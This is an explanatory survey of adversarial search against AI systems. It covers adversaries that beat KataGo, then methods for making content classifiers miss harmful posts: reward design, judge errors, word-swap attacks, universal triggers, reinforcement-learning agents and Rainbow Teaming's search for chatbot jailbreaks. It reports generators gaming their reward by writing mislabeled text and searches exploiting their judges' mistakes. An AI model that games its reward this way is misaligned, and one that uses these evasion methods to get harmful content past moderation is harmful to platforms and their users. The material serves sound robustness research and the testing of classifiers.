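Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that has transformer layers between the convolutional ones. They started games from 24 positions in which the ring adversary had already set up its attack, and played each position 30 times. The convolutional network lost 70% of the games and the mixed one lost 24%. However, the opponent was the original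 adversary. KataGo's official patch had done even better against that adversary, but failed as soon as someone trained a new one.

### What the patches achieved

The table gives the results for the main adversaries. The training costs include the earlier runs from which each adversary was fine-tuned.

| Target program | Adversary | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Adversary's wins at lower visits | Adversary's wins at higher visits |
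|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched KataGo | Original ring | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 91% at 512 | not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring | 4,476 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big ring | 3,671 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
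| KataGo after nine rounds | Bamboo joint | 1,401 | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Early passing | 2,434 | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring | 2,632 | not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

The patches did not make the programs as robust as human players. The team judged that an amateur could defend against each of these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before it was too late.

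The figures for training compute are more encouraging. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, point out that the new attacks took more compute to find than the original. In the table, this is true of the ring attacks on patched KataGo that still work when it searches deeply. They took about 1.7 to 3.3 times as much compute as the original and won less often. The gift and bamboo-joint attacks took less compute than the original, but they work only against shallower search. Even the adversary that needed the most compute took just 26% of the amount that went into its target.

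More thinking time helped KataGo a lot against the gift, bamboo-joint and early-passing attacks. It helped less against the strongest ring adversaries than against a copy of KataGo, so the patched programs fell short on this measure too.

The team still thinks that a Go program could become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. That would require either more efficient ways of finding attacks or a training method that lets the program generalize from a few examples, as people do. They also suggest updating the program while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, because these searches rely on an opponent that doesn't change.

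### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have kept adding examples of blind spots to its training. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's download page for unofficial versions, says that one privately tuned network may lack recent fixes because this training was continuing through 2025.

David Wu described the results in an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He said the program now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". He said there are too many possible combinations of groups and liberties to cover by hand, so some large ring will still fool the network.

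KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that switched to the new networks in summer 2026, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Those improvements are in ordinary play and don't show whether the new networks resist rings any better. Testing that would take a newly trained adversary.

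The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in July 2026, after receiving a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by calmly building territory, without capturing a ring, so his victory has little to do with whether the patches worked.

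## How is the search set up for a content classifier?

The kind of search that beat KataGo is simpler in one respect when used against a content classifier, because the classifier gives a single verdict and the adversary has no replies to predict. But it is harder to decide whether the adversary won. Go has rules for this, while the search against a classifier needs a judge to decide whether, for example, a rewritten insult is still an insult. The judge can be a group of people or another model, and its mistakes end up in the results.

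### The objective in symbols

The search usually starts from seeds, which are posts that people have already labelled. The adversary turns a seed x into a new text u. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), a team based mostly at Google, set three conditions for u. Slightly simplified, they are:

y(u) = y(x)

f(u) ≠ y(u)

T(u) ⊄ K

Here y is the true label (harmful or harmless) and f(u) is the classifier's verdict on u. T(u) is the set of types of harm in u, such as insult or threat, and K is the set of known types. The first condition is label preservation, the second is that the classifier gets u wrong, and the third is that u contains at least one type of harm not in K. Without the third condition, a search could look productive while returning only variations on one failure.

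The first two conditions also apply to a search for harmless posts that a classifier wrongly flags. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) used 25 existing attack methods to make toxicity classifiers miss toxic text and flag harmless text, and found that wrong flags seemed harder to produce.

### Four rewrites

Suppose the seed is an insult, insults are the only known type of harm, and the classifier flags anything that scores 0.5 or more. The adversary produces four rewrites.

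| Rewrite | Classifier's score | Still harmful? | Type of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | 0.81 | yes | insult | flagged, so no error |
| Softened into polite disagreement | 0.06 | no | none | passed, correctly |
| Same insult, indirectly worded | 0.35 | yes | insult | an error of a known type |
| Insult with an implied threat | 0.22 | yes | insult and threat | a discovery |

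Three of the four rewrites got past the classifier, but only two of those were errors, and only one, the implied threat, was an error of a new type. So far it is a single confident mistake, which does not yet make it a blind spot.

### Turning the conditions into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a text generator against a guard model with the reward

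r(u) = −log p(y | u)

where p(y | u) is the probability that the guard model gives to the seed's label y. The less likely the model thinks the correct label is, the more the generator earns.

In the example, y is "harmful", so p is the classifier's score. With natural logarithms, the synonym swap earns 0.21, the reworded insult 1.05 and the implied threat 1.51. The polite disagreement earns the most, 2.81, because the classifier correctly gives it a low score. An adversary can therefore increase its reward by writing harmless text.

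Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the generator different instructions for safe and unsafe seeds, and assumed that each rewrite kept its seed's label. They also subtracted a penalty, β × D, where D measures how far the generator has drifted from the language model it started as and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages gibberish but is unlikely to discourage polite disagreement, which is ordinary text.

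In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a team at Apple (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a generator only for how badly the classifier did on its output, with nothing to ensure that the text matched its label. Training on that output brought no real improvement, so the team read some of it and found that the generator had learned to write unsafe text labeled safe and safe text labeled unsafe. The classifier could judge such text correctly and still be marked wrong. The team also saw generators collapse into repetitive nonsense when the rewards lacked diversity and the training method did too little to limit drift.

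The obvious fix is to include the judge in the reward. One simple version is

R(u) = h(u) × n(u) × r(u)

where h(u) is 1 if the judge considers u harmful and 0 otherwise, and n(u) is 1 if the judge finds a new type of harm and 0 otherwise. Multiplying matters here. If the reward added the three parts together, the polite disagreement could still make up for being harmless by scoring very low. With multiplication, only the implied threat earns anything.

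But an adversary that earns zero almost every time has little to learn from. The KataGo team dealt with a similar problem by first training its adversary against weak opponents. Here a designer could set n(u) to 0.2 for known types of harm. The synonym swap would then earn 0.04, the reworded insult 0.21 and the implied threat still 1.51, so the adversary would get some reward for partial progress.

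The adversary can also exploit the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes the polite disagreement for a new kind of harm, that rewrite scores 2.81 again and becomes the highest-scoring one. A search that runs long enough will tend to find the judge's errors along with the classifier's, because both are rewarded in the same way.

### What to ask the judge

Many early attacks on text classifiers swapped words for synonyms and used software to check that the new sentence was similar to the original. Some studies then asked people to rate the similarity. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticizes this approach, since people may give a high rating just because only a few words differ. The paper recommends asking them directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

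Attacks did worse when people were asked directly whether the meaning had been preserved. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers generally disagreed that the swapped-in words kept the meaning. Human attackers had the same problem. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people who swapped words by hand changed a classifier's verdict about half the time. Independent readers found that only 58% of those successful rewrites kept the intended sentiment, which cuts the success rate from roughly 50% to 29%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the term "real" attack success rate for one that counts only rewrites that readers accept as having the same meaning.

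For moderation, though, the judge should check the rewrite against the written policy instead of comparing its meaning with the seed's. The implied threat changes the meaning of the seed and is still a valid find. A rewrite can also stay close to the original but lose the part that broke the rule. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check similarity, and it gave high scores to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. When the team read the output, they found that hateful comments had often become less aggressive.

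Zhu and colleagues' attacks produced 936,742 rewrites of toxic comments that fooled a classifier. Human annotators checked a random sample of 200 and found 88.5% still toxic. In one rewrite that was no longer toxic, a word swap had turned a complaint about incompetent officials into praise.

The team then removed duplicates, bad grammar and unnatural text, and used two models to filter out rewrites that were no longer toxic. The first was a general-purpose language model, whose better configuration was right 76% of the time. The second was a smaller classifier that the team had trained on human labels. The team kept only rewrites that both models judged toxic. This left 264,672 rewrites, of which annotators judged 94.2% toxic, again based on a sample of 200.

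The toxicity filter made the data cleaner, but it also removed many toxic rewrites. Just before the filter there were 401,782 rewrites, about 88% of them toxic. If the samples are representative, the filter removed roughly 30,000 harmless rewrites and 100,000 toxic ones. In a search, each of those 100,000 would count as a real error that the judge threw away. A more lenient judge would discard fewer real errors but accept more false ones. Nobody knows whether the discarded errors included the most unusual ones.

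### Correcting for the judge's errors

People can't read a million rewrites, so most searches use a model as the judge. If its error rates are known, some arithmetic can correct the totals. Let θ be the true share of harmful texts among those judged, q₁ the share of harmful texts that the judge recognizes as harmful, and q₀ the share of harmless texts that it recognizes as harmless. The share that the judge reports as harmful is

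p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 as an example. Such a judge would correctly label 90% of harmful rewrites and 70% of harmless ones. If 20% of the rewrites that get past a classifier are still harmful, the judge would label 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42% of them harmful, more than double the true share. The formula corrects this to 20%. If none of the rewrites were harmful, the judge would still label 30% of them harmful.

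Researchers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ by comparing the judge with people on a sample of texts, and the correction only works if that sample resembles what the search produces. An adversary rewarded for fooling the judge will move away from texts like those in the sample, towards ones the judge gets wrong. If the search drifts towards texts on which q₀ is only 0.5, the judge's reported rate is 58%, and the correction, still using 0.7, gives 47% instead of the correct 20%.

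Tests of chatbots provide evidence of this problem. In these tests, the judge decides whether an attack made the chatbot give a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and changing their thresholds did not help.

That result is a little less bad than it sounds, because the human annotators saw only answers that a fifth judge had already marked as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which any judge would get right. But a search reports those marked answers as successes, so the sample is the right one for this purpose.

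One attack in the study tries each request up to 10,000 times and keeps whatever the judge marks as harmful. With that many tries, it collects the judge's false positives, though it wasn't designed to. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem either. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. Shared errors are a particular worry when the target is itself a classifier, because a judge with the same blind spot will label the harmful rewrite harmless, and the search will discard an example it was meant to find.

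### Google's test of Perspective

Lal and colleagues tried the full objective on Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity and is now closing. They had grey-box access because Perspective returns scores.

The seeds came from CivilComments, a public collection of forum comments that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity and for five types of harm: insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit content and identity attacks, which target people for belonging to a group. In each test, the team held out one type and used 25 comments without it as seeds. A rewrite counted as new if it contained the held-out type.

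Some of the methods edited individual words, for example by replacing them with synonyms from WordNet, a large database of word meanings. Others used a language model to rewrite the whole comment. One of these, Polyjuice, uses the small model GPT-2. The rest used PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, with its safety filters off. PaLM 2 rewrote each comment to make its toxicity harder to detect, either directly or after explaining why the comment was toxic.

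The team's own method, discover-adapt, adds a step meant to push the search towards new types of harm. In this discover step, PaLM 2 lists either five kinds of toxicity found in the seed or 25 likely to appear on a comment forum. In the adapt step, it rewrites the seed to fit one of those kinds, again making the toxicity harder to detect. Drawing five kinds at random from the list of 25 worked best. With identity attacks held out, 26% of the rewrites made this way contained one, compared with 13% when the kinds came from the seed.

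The table shows the results for that held-out type.

| Method | Fooled Perspective | Judged to be an identity attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word edits | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Synonym swaps | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Words filled in by a language model | 8% | 16% | 0% |
| Polyjuice | 44% | 7% | 2.8% |
| PaLM 2, direct rewriting | 48% | 7% | 2.4% |
| PaLM 2, explaining first | 57% | 4% | 0% |
| Discover-adapt | 22% | 26% | 5.0% |

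Rewriting with a language model fooled Perspective far more often than editing words, but the rewrites mostly stayed within the types of harm already in the seeds. Discover-adapt reached the held-out type more often but fooled Perspective less often. Results were similar for the other held-out types. Synonym swaps fooled Perspective 6% to 20% of the time, and Polyjuice did so 35% to 49% of the time. The highest rate of both fooling Perspective and reaching the held-out type was 5.4% of attempts, by Polyjuice with threats held out.

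These percentages come from repeated samples of 50 rewrites, so 5.4% is two or three comments, and a few judging errors could change it completely. PaLM 2 also judged whether each rewrite contained the held-out type, and it probably made more than a few errors. On samples with equal numbers of positive and negative comments, its agreement with the crowd workers' labels ranged from 76% for insults to 86% for sexually explicit content, which the team considered good enough.

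The judge looks less reliable when the thing being counted is rare. If its errors were equally common in both directions, it would find the held-out type in 14% to 24% of comments that didn't contain it. Replacing a few words with synonyms should seldom turn a comment into a new type of harm, yet the judge found a new type in 10% to 34% of cases. For insults the figure was 24%, almost exactly what the judge's error rate alone would predict. Discover-adapt's figures for new types ran from 14% to 26%, and most of them are also hard to distinguish from the judge's mistakes. The clearest exception is its 26% for identity attacks, where the judge's error rate was 16%.

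The team checked the first condition of the objective even less. They instructed PaLM 2 to keep the comments toxic but did not report separately testing whether it had. Some of the 57% counted as fooling Perspective may therefore resemble the polite disagreement in the toy example, and Perspective may have been right about them.

The team acknowledged that what counts as a separate type of harm is subjective and that the results depend on the quality of the language model. Models have improved a great deal since PaLM 2, so a newer one would probably follow the instructions better. The experiment would still test whether a search can move away from its starting examples, which is easier than finding a type of harm that nobody has named. The held-out types were missing from the seeds, but PaLM 2 could already name them, and its list of 25 kinds of toxicity began with threats.

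## Which search algorithms are used, and how well do they work?

Most searches on text classifiers edit one post until the verdict changes, then start from scratch on the next. The adversary that beat KataGo instead used what it learned from each game in all the later ones. A few research teams have built adversaries that learn in this way from one post to the next. These take far more queries to set up, and whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends mainly on how many posts the adversary will test and how long those posts are.

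### Swapping words in a single post

The standard method first ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the classifier's score. It removes or masks each word in turn and records how far the score falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects replacements from a thesaurus or from a language model that predicts which words would fit the sentence. It tries each replacement and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the classifier's verdict hasn't changed, it goes on to the next word in the ranking.

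A search that ranks words before replacing them needs grey-box access, because the ranking relies on small changes in the classifier's score. It also uses many queries. For a 20-word post with 10 candidate replacements per word, the ranking takes 20 queries and changing three words takes another 30. For a 700-word article, the program sends 700 queries before it replaces anything.

Such methods are hard to compare when every team uses its own data and definition of success. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces a benchmark, BODEGA, to address this. In its four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack, classifiers have to recognize articles from hyperpartisan news sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that begin with a rumour.

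The benchmark gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = verdict changed × meaning kept × characters kept

The first factor is 1 if the classifier's verdict changed and 0 if it did not. The second comes from a model trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The third is

1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Suppose a search changes 5 characters of a 100-character post, the similarity model gives 0.80, and the verdict changes. The score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the search fails on a second post, that post scores 0 and the average is 0.38.

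Przybyła and colleagues ran eight existing search methods against four classifiers. BERT-ATTACK performed best overall. It follows the steps above and gets its replacements from BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows its results averaged over the four classifiers, with any changed verdict counted as a success.

| Task | Text | Verdicts changed | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
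| Propaganda | single sentence | 72% | 0.46 | 76 |
| Fact-checking | claim with evidence | 83% | 0.57 | 153 |
| Rumours | Twitter thread | 62% | 0.25 | 860 |
| Hyperpartisan news | whole article | 90% | 0.56 | 910 |

A longer search can find slightly better edits. Another method keeps a population of altered versions, then copies and combines the most promising ones. It reached 0.49 on propaganda sentences but needed 887 queries per sentence.

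More accurate classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. The four targets were a small neural network trained from scratch, BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma, a more recent language model. The small network was the easiest to fool. Measured only on harmful texts that each classifier had originally caught, BERT was the most robust of the four on every task except news. On fact-checking, the larger Gemma was more accurate than BERT, but the best attack on it scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT.

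### What the BODEGA score leaves out

A search of this kind stops as soon as the classifier's score crosses the threshold. In one example from the BODEGA benchmark, the classifier was 95% sure that a sentence was propaganda. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and found a single-word change that lowered this to 45%. BODEGA counts that as a full success and gives no extra credit when the classifier is confidently wrong, but a platform that sends doubtful posts to reviewers would probably have caught the altered sentence.

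No one checks whether the altered text still deserves its label, either; the similarity rating is used instead. When the team read the 20 highest-scoring results in each task, they judged that 14 of the 80 had changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those 14 were rumour threads, where changing a word or two in the first post can change what the whole thread is about. These were the best-scoring results against the weakest classifier, so typical results may well be worse.

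The third factor penalizes rewording even when the meaning stays the same. This makes sense when searching for tiny edits that change a classifier's verdict, but a moderation classifier also needs to catch threats that have been completely reworded.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one team's entry in a competition to maximize the BODEGA score against three classifiers. According to a later paper by some of BODEGA's creators, people who read the entries found that replacing words often changed the meaning of the whole phrase, and that the automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgement. The scores are still useful for comparing methods that make similar kinds of edit, but much less useful for estimating how many real errors a classifier makes.

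### One change for every input

Some algorithms search for a single change that causes errors on many inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings of words that cause a wrong verdict when placed in front of any text in a dataset.

Their method needs white-box access. It puts a few placeholder words in front of a batch of texts and measures the loss L, which is low when the model gives the wrong verdict that the adversary wants. Inside the model, each word is a list of numbers, called a vector. The gradient ∇L shows how a small change in a placeholder's vector e would affect the loss. For every other word in the vocabulary, with vector e′, the search estimates the effect of a swap as

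(e′ − e) · ∇L

The words with the most negative estimated values are the most promising. The estimates are rough, but the search can make them for the entire vocabulary without running the model once per word. The search then tests the top candidates on the batch, keeps the best combinations and repeats with new batches.

Wallace and colleagues tested this search on a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" in front of a bad review would change what it says. Adding one word to positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86% to 46%. Three words reduced it to 29%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

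In another test, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word reduced accuracy to almost zero on pairs where the second sentence did follow. The same happened to a model that the search had never used, whose accuracy fell by about 90 percentage points. However, several of the most effective words were negative, and a negative word at the start of a sentence can change its meaning, so the model may sometimes have been right to change its answer. The team's explanation is that the words exploited known biases in the training data.

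Once found, a trigger can be reused without further queries. It is also already a pattern, so nobody has to work out what many separate failures have in common. But the patterns found in 2019 were mostly strings of unrelated words that no ordinary user would write. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect these strings, and searches for natural-sounding triggers instead.

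### ReinforceBug

The methods most similar to the Go one treat editing as a game. The classifier takes the place of the frozen KataGo, each edit is a move, and reinforcement learning finds a policy for choosing edits. Unlike a trigger, the policy can make different edits to different posts.

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trained a reinforcement learning agent with grey-box access against classifiers for email spam, Twitter spam, toxic comments and review sentiment. The agent works on a whole collection of texts at once.

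- **State:** a list of influential words from the collection. The program finds them by deleting a word from the texts that contain it and averaging the effect on the classifier's scores.
- **Action:** a choice of one word, one kind of edit (such as a synonym or a typing error) and one replacement. The program applies the edit to every text that contains the word, unless it has already fooled the classifier with that text.
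- **Reward:** the fall in the classifier's score, averaged over the edited texts. For texts that fool the classifier, the reward also goes up with similarity to the original and down with spelling mistakes, grammatical mistakes and the share of words changed.

The agent is not allowed to edit web addresses or certain other details. This matters for spam, because a message with a broken link no longer does what the spammer wants. In the same tests, TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution method, changed 99% of the links in the spam tweets it altered.

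After training, the team tested the agent on unseen texts from the same sources. They compared it with TextFooler and TextBugger, neither of which learns from one text to the next. TextBugger also makes spelling changes. The table shows the share of texts on which each method fooled the classifier.

| Classifier | TextBugger | TextFooler | ReinforceBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 42% | 21% | 32% |
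| Twitter spam | 65% | 13% | 13% |
| Toxic comments | 34% | 16% | 30% |
| Review sentiment | 50% | 39% | 46% |

TextBugger had the highest success rates, but it changed 21% to 39% of the words, compared with 6% to 13% for ReinforceBug, so many of TextBugger's successes are probably not valid. ReinforceBug's learned agent did much better than TextFooler on toxic comments but no better on tweets. Tweets are short and full of unusual words, and the agent can only edit words from the list it trained on.

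Sabir and colleagues measured running time rather than counting queries. On unseen toxic comments, ReinforceBug took about 9 hours and TextFooler about 15, excluding training time. Between 65% and 72% of ReinforceBug's altered toxic comments also fooled three other models trained for the same task. This suggests a weakness in the training data, which all the models shared.

### XARELLO

ReinforceBug edits a word the same way wherever it appears. XARELLO, which Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) present in *Know Thine Enemy*, chooses its edits based on the whole text. The state is the current text and the classifier's original verdict. Each action replaces a word or part of a word with one of twenty candidates that BERT proposes. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the verdict changes, and otherwise a reward equal to how far the score moved toward a different verdict.

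The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking each possible action a in a given state s. This value includes the immediate reward and the discounted rewards that the action makes possible later.

Suppose a classifier gives a harmful post a score of 0.90 and flags anything at 0.50 or above. Edit A lowers the score to 0.65, but no later edit lowers it any further. Edit B lowers it only to 0.75, but a second edit then takes it below 0.50. If future rewards count for half, the values are

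A: 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

B: 0.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

A method that always takes the biggest immediate drop chooses A and gets stuck, but an agent that has seen similar posts can learn to choose B.

During training, the agent makes several short attempts on each text, sometimes choosing at random to explore. It then stops learning and attacks new texts. The tests used the BODEGA tasks and three classifiers, and compared the agent with BERT-ATTACK and with an untrained copy of XARELLO, which shows how much of the result comes from learning. The figures below are for the BERT classifier and count only harmful texts that it had correctly flagged. Each cell gives the BODEGA score, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

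| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.50 (100) | 0.43 (76) | 0.52 (53) |
| Fact-checking | 0.41 (207) | 0.47 (101) | 0.76 (8) |
| Rumours | 0.30 (366) | 0.32 (423) | 0.43 (223) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.57 (754) | 0.18 (796) | 0.25 (691) |

On fact-checking, the trained agent changed the classifier's verdict on every text, using about eight queries each. Its consistency on new texts suggests that the classifier has a general weakness that the agent has learned.

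On news articles, XARELLO did much worse than BERT-ATTACK. A long article offers more than 10,000 possible edits at each step, and a few edits rarely change the classifier's verdict. During training, the agent could make only five edits per attempt, so it had few successes to learn from. XARELLO's developers suggest allowing more edits per attempt as training progresses.

The query counts exclude training. The agent trained on up to 3,200 texts, going through them twenty times with up to 25 queries per text each time, so training took at most 1.6 million queries for one classifier and one task. On fact-checking, the trained agent uses 199 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK. If training used the full 1.6 million, the agent would have to attack about 8,000 texts to make up for them. A company testing its own classifier can easily run that many queries. For an outsider, the number is a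 serious obstacle, and *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning is impractical against detectors that limit or charge for queries. The policy can also become outdated when the platform retrains its classifier.

Some of XARELLO's successes may not be real classifier errors. The team examined 67 propaganda sentences that had fooled BERT after editing. The agent often replaced parts of words, which produced misspellings and nonsense words. It also often replaced an emotionally charged word with a bland one. Propaganda often works through loaded language, so a classifier that lowers its score after such a change may be right. The softened insult in the earlier example of four rewrites has the same problem.

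Reinforcement learning can also search over things other than words. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023) uses it against detectors that judge a story by who shares it. The attack changes only the pattern of sharing, so the story's true label stays the same.

### Learning to fool image classifiers

Preserving the correct label is also easier with images, because a program can make changes too small for people to notice. Limiting the size of the change removes the need for a judge to check that the label still applies.

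Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, trained agents against three image classifiers on two standard datasets, one of small photographs of objects and one of house numbers. The agent's input is the current image, its true label and the classifier's output. At each step, the agent picks a few of the image's 3,072 colour values and shifts each slightly. The reward is the fall in the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct answer, and the program undoes any change that doesn't help. One version of the method caps the total distortion, and the other instead lowers the reward as distortion increases.

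The agents trained on half of the images and did about equally well on the other half, so they had learned something general about each classifier. The three methods they were compared with treat each image separately. The strongest, Square Attack, tries random square patches and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence.

The headline result is up to 17 percentage points more successes than the best of these methods, with 31% fewer queries. It comes from one classifier on the house numbers, where the uncapped agent succeeded on 65% of images and Square Attack on 48%. But the agent also distorted the images more, with an average distortion of 0.42 compared with 0.30. The capped agent is a fairer comparison because its average distortion was also 0.30. It succeeded on 60% of images and used 255 queries per success, compared with 273 for Square Attack. That is still a clear gain in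 successes, but with only 7% fewer queries. On another classifier, a vision transformer, Square Attack did slightly better than the capped agent on the photographs.

An agent can also seem to improve during training just because the later images are easier. *RLGPA* (2026), which trains an agent to search using only the classifier's final decisions, checks for this on a fixed set of 20 images not used in training. Before training, the search had to change a median of 165 values per image. After training, it changed fewer values in all 20 images, with a median reduction of 131. The sample is small, but an improvement on every image is hard to attribute to luck.

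### Rewriting with a language model

Attackers on a real platform can't send hundreds of versions of a post without someone noticing. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore allows only 50 queries per text, citing estimates that social networks accept between 10 and 100 posts per user per day. Limits in image research are often far higher. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) allows 10,000 queries per image and describes this as common practice.

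TREPAT uses a language model to avoid wasting queries on unpromising edits. It divides the text into short fragments and asks the model to reword each one. TREPAT then compares each rewording with the original and breaks the differences into small changes, each replacing one phrase with another. It tries these changes on the original text one at a time and keeps the five versions with the lowest scores. It then adds a second change to each of those, and so on, a procedure called beam search. If it runs out of changes, it asks the language model to reword the best version so far. TREPAT doesn't need the ranking queries that BERT-ATTACK starts with.

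The table gives BODEGA scores against the BERT classifier with the 50-query limit. It includes a simpler version of TREPAT, which sends the classifier the complete rewordings without breaking them down.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, complete rewordings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
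| Rumours | 320 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it used up its queries on ranking words. Complete rewordings changed the classification of 30% of the articles. Across four tasks and four classifiers, one of the two versions of TREPAT scored best in 15 of the 16 combinations. At 250 queries, however, an older beam-search method scored best.

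Rewording entire texts used to be a poor strategy. The original BODEGA tests included a paraphrasing program from 2018, which changed the verdict on 82% of news articles with about 12 queries each. It did so by practically destroying the articles, and its BODEGA score was 0.00. The language models in TREPAT are small (1 to 9 billion parameters) but keep far more of the meaning, and the larger ones were not consistently better.

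Two linguists compared TREPAT's results with those of the best competing method, without knowing which was which. Where they had a preference, they thought TREPAT had kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Their preferences on which text sounded more natural were close to even. This is better evidence than an automatic similarity rating, but the linguists could prefer one altered text to another even if neither still deserved its original label.

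Language models also tend to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which the team lists as a limitation. This would matter more in a search for missed hate speech, because the euphemism may be harmless. The Google team that tested Perspective turned off its language model's safety filters, which partly solves the problem.

TREPAT works under a realistic query limit, but it uses the classifier's numerical score, which an ordinary user would not see. The team kept the score partly to make the tool useful to companies testing their own filters and not to people trying to get past them.

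### Searching for variety

None of the methods described so far rewards finding a new kind of failure. One solution is to reward novelty directly. Another is to divide the possible failures into categories beforehand and search for the worst example in each.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach, but targeted chatbots rather than content classifiers. It searched for requests that led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer and kept them in a grid of ten types of harm by ten styles of request, with one request in each cell.

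At each step, the program picks a request from anywhere in the grid and a different target cell, favouring cells whose current requests are weak. A language model rewrites the request to fit the target cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the chatbot answers the new request. A judge model then compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current request, and the cell keeps whichever request led to the less safe answer.

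The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each on a fixed scale, because once several requests reach the maximum score, the search cannot identify the best one. The team also expected comparisons to be harder to exploit than scores.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the requests in the grid produced unsafe answers from two versions of Meta's Llama, according to GPT-4. For two other chatbots, the figure was 98%. These percentages count only the best request in each cell and ignore the failures along the way, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. For Llama, the search succeeded in about 92 of 100 categories, using roughly 20 queries per category.

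The search did worse when it had to write every request from scratch, and also when it could only improve requests within their own cells. Apparently, a request that works for one type of harm is a good starting point for another.

The same design would suit a content classifier, with types of harm as the rows of the grid and ways of expressing them as the columns. Each cell would hold the harmful post that the classifier scored lowest, and a judge would have to confirm that the post was still harmful. A column full of very low scores would strongly suggest a blind spot, because its posts would share a known way of expressing harm. Someone would still have to measure how often the classifier fails on such posts.

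The main limitation of a fixed grid is that people choose the categories. Lal and colleagues wanted their search to find types of harm that were not on the list, but the grid only ensures that the search covers the categories on it.

### The methods side by side

The table summarizes what each method needs and what carries over from one input to the next. The query counts come from different targets and tasks, so they show only rough differences in scale.

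| Method | Access | Queries to the target | Reuse on new inputs | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
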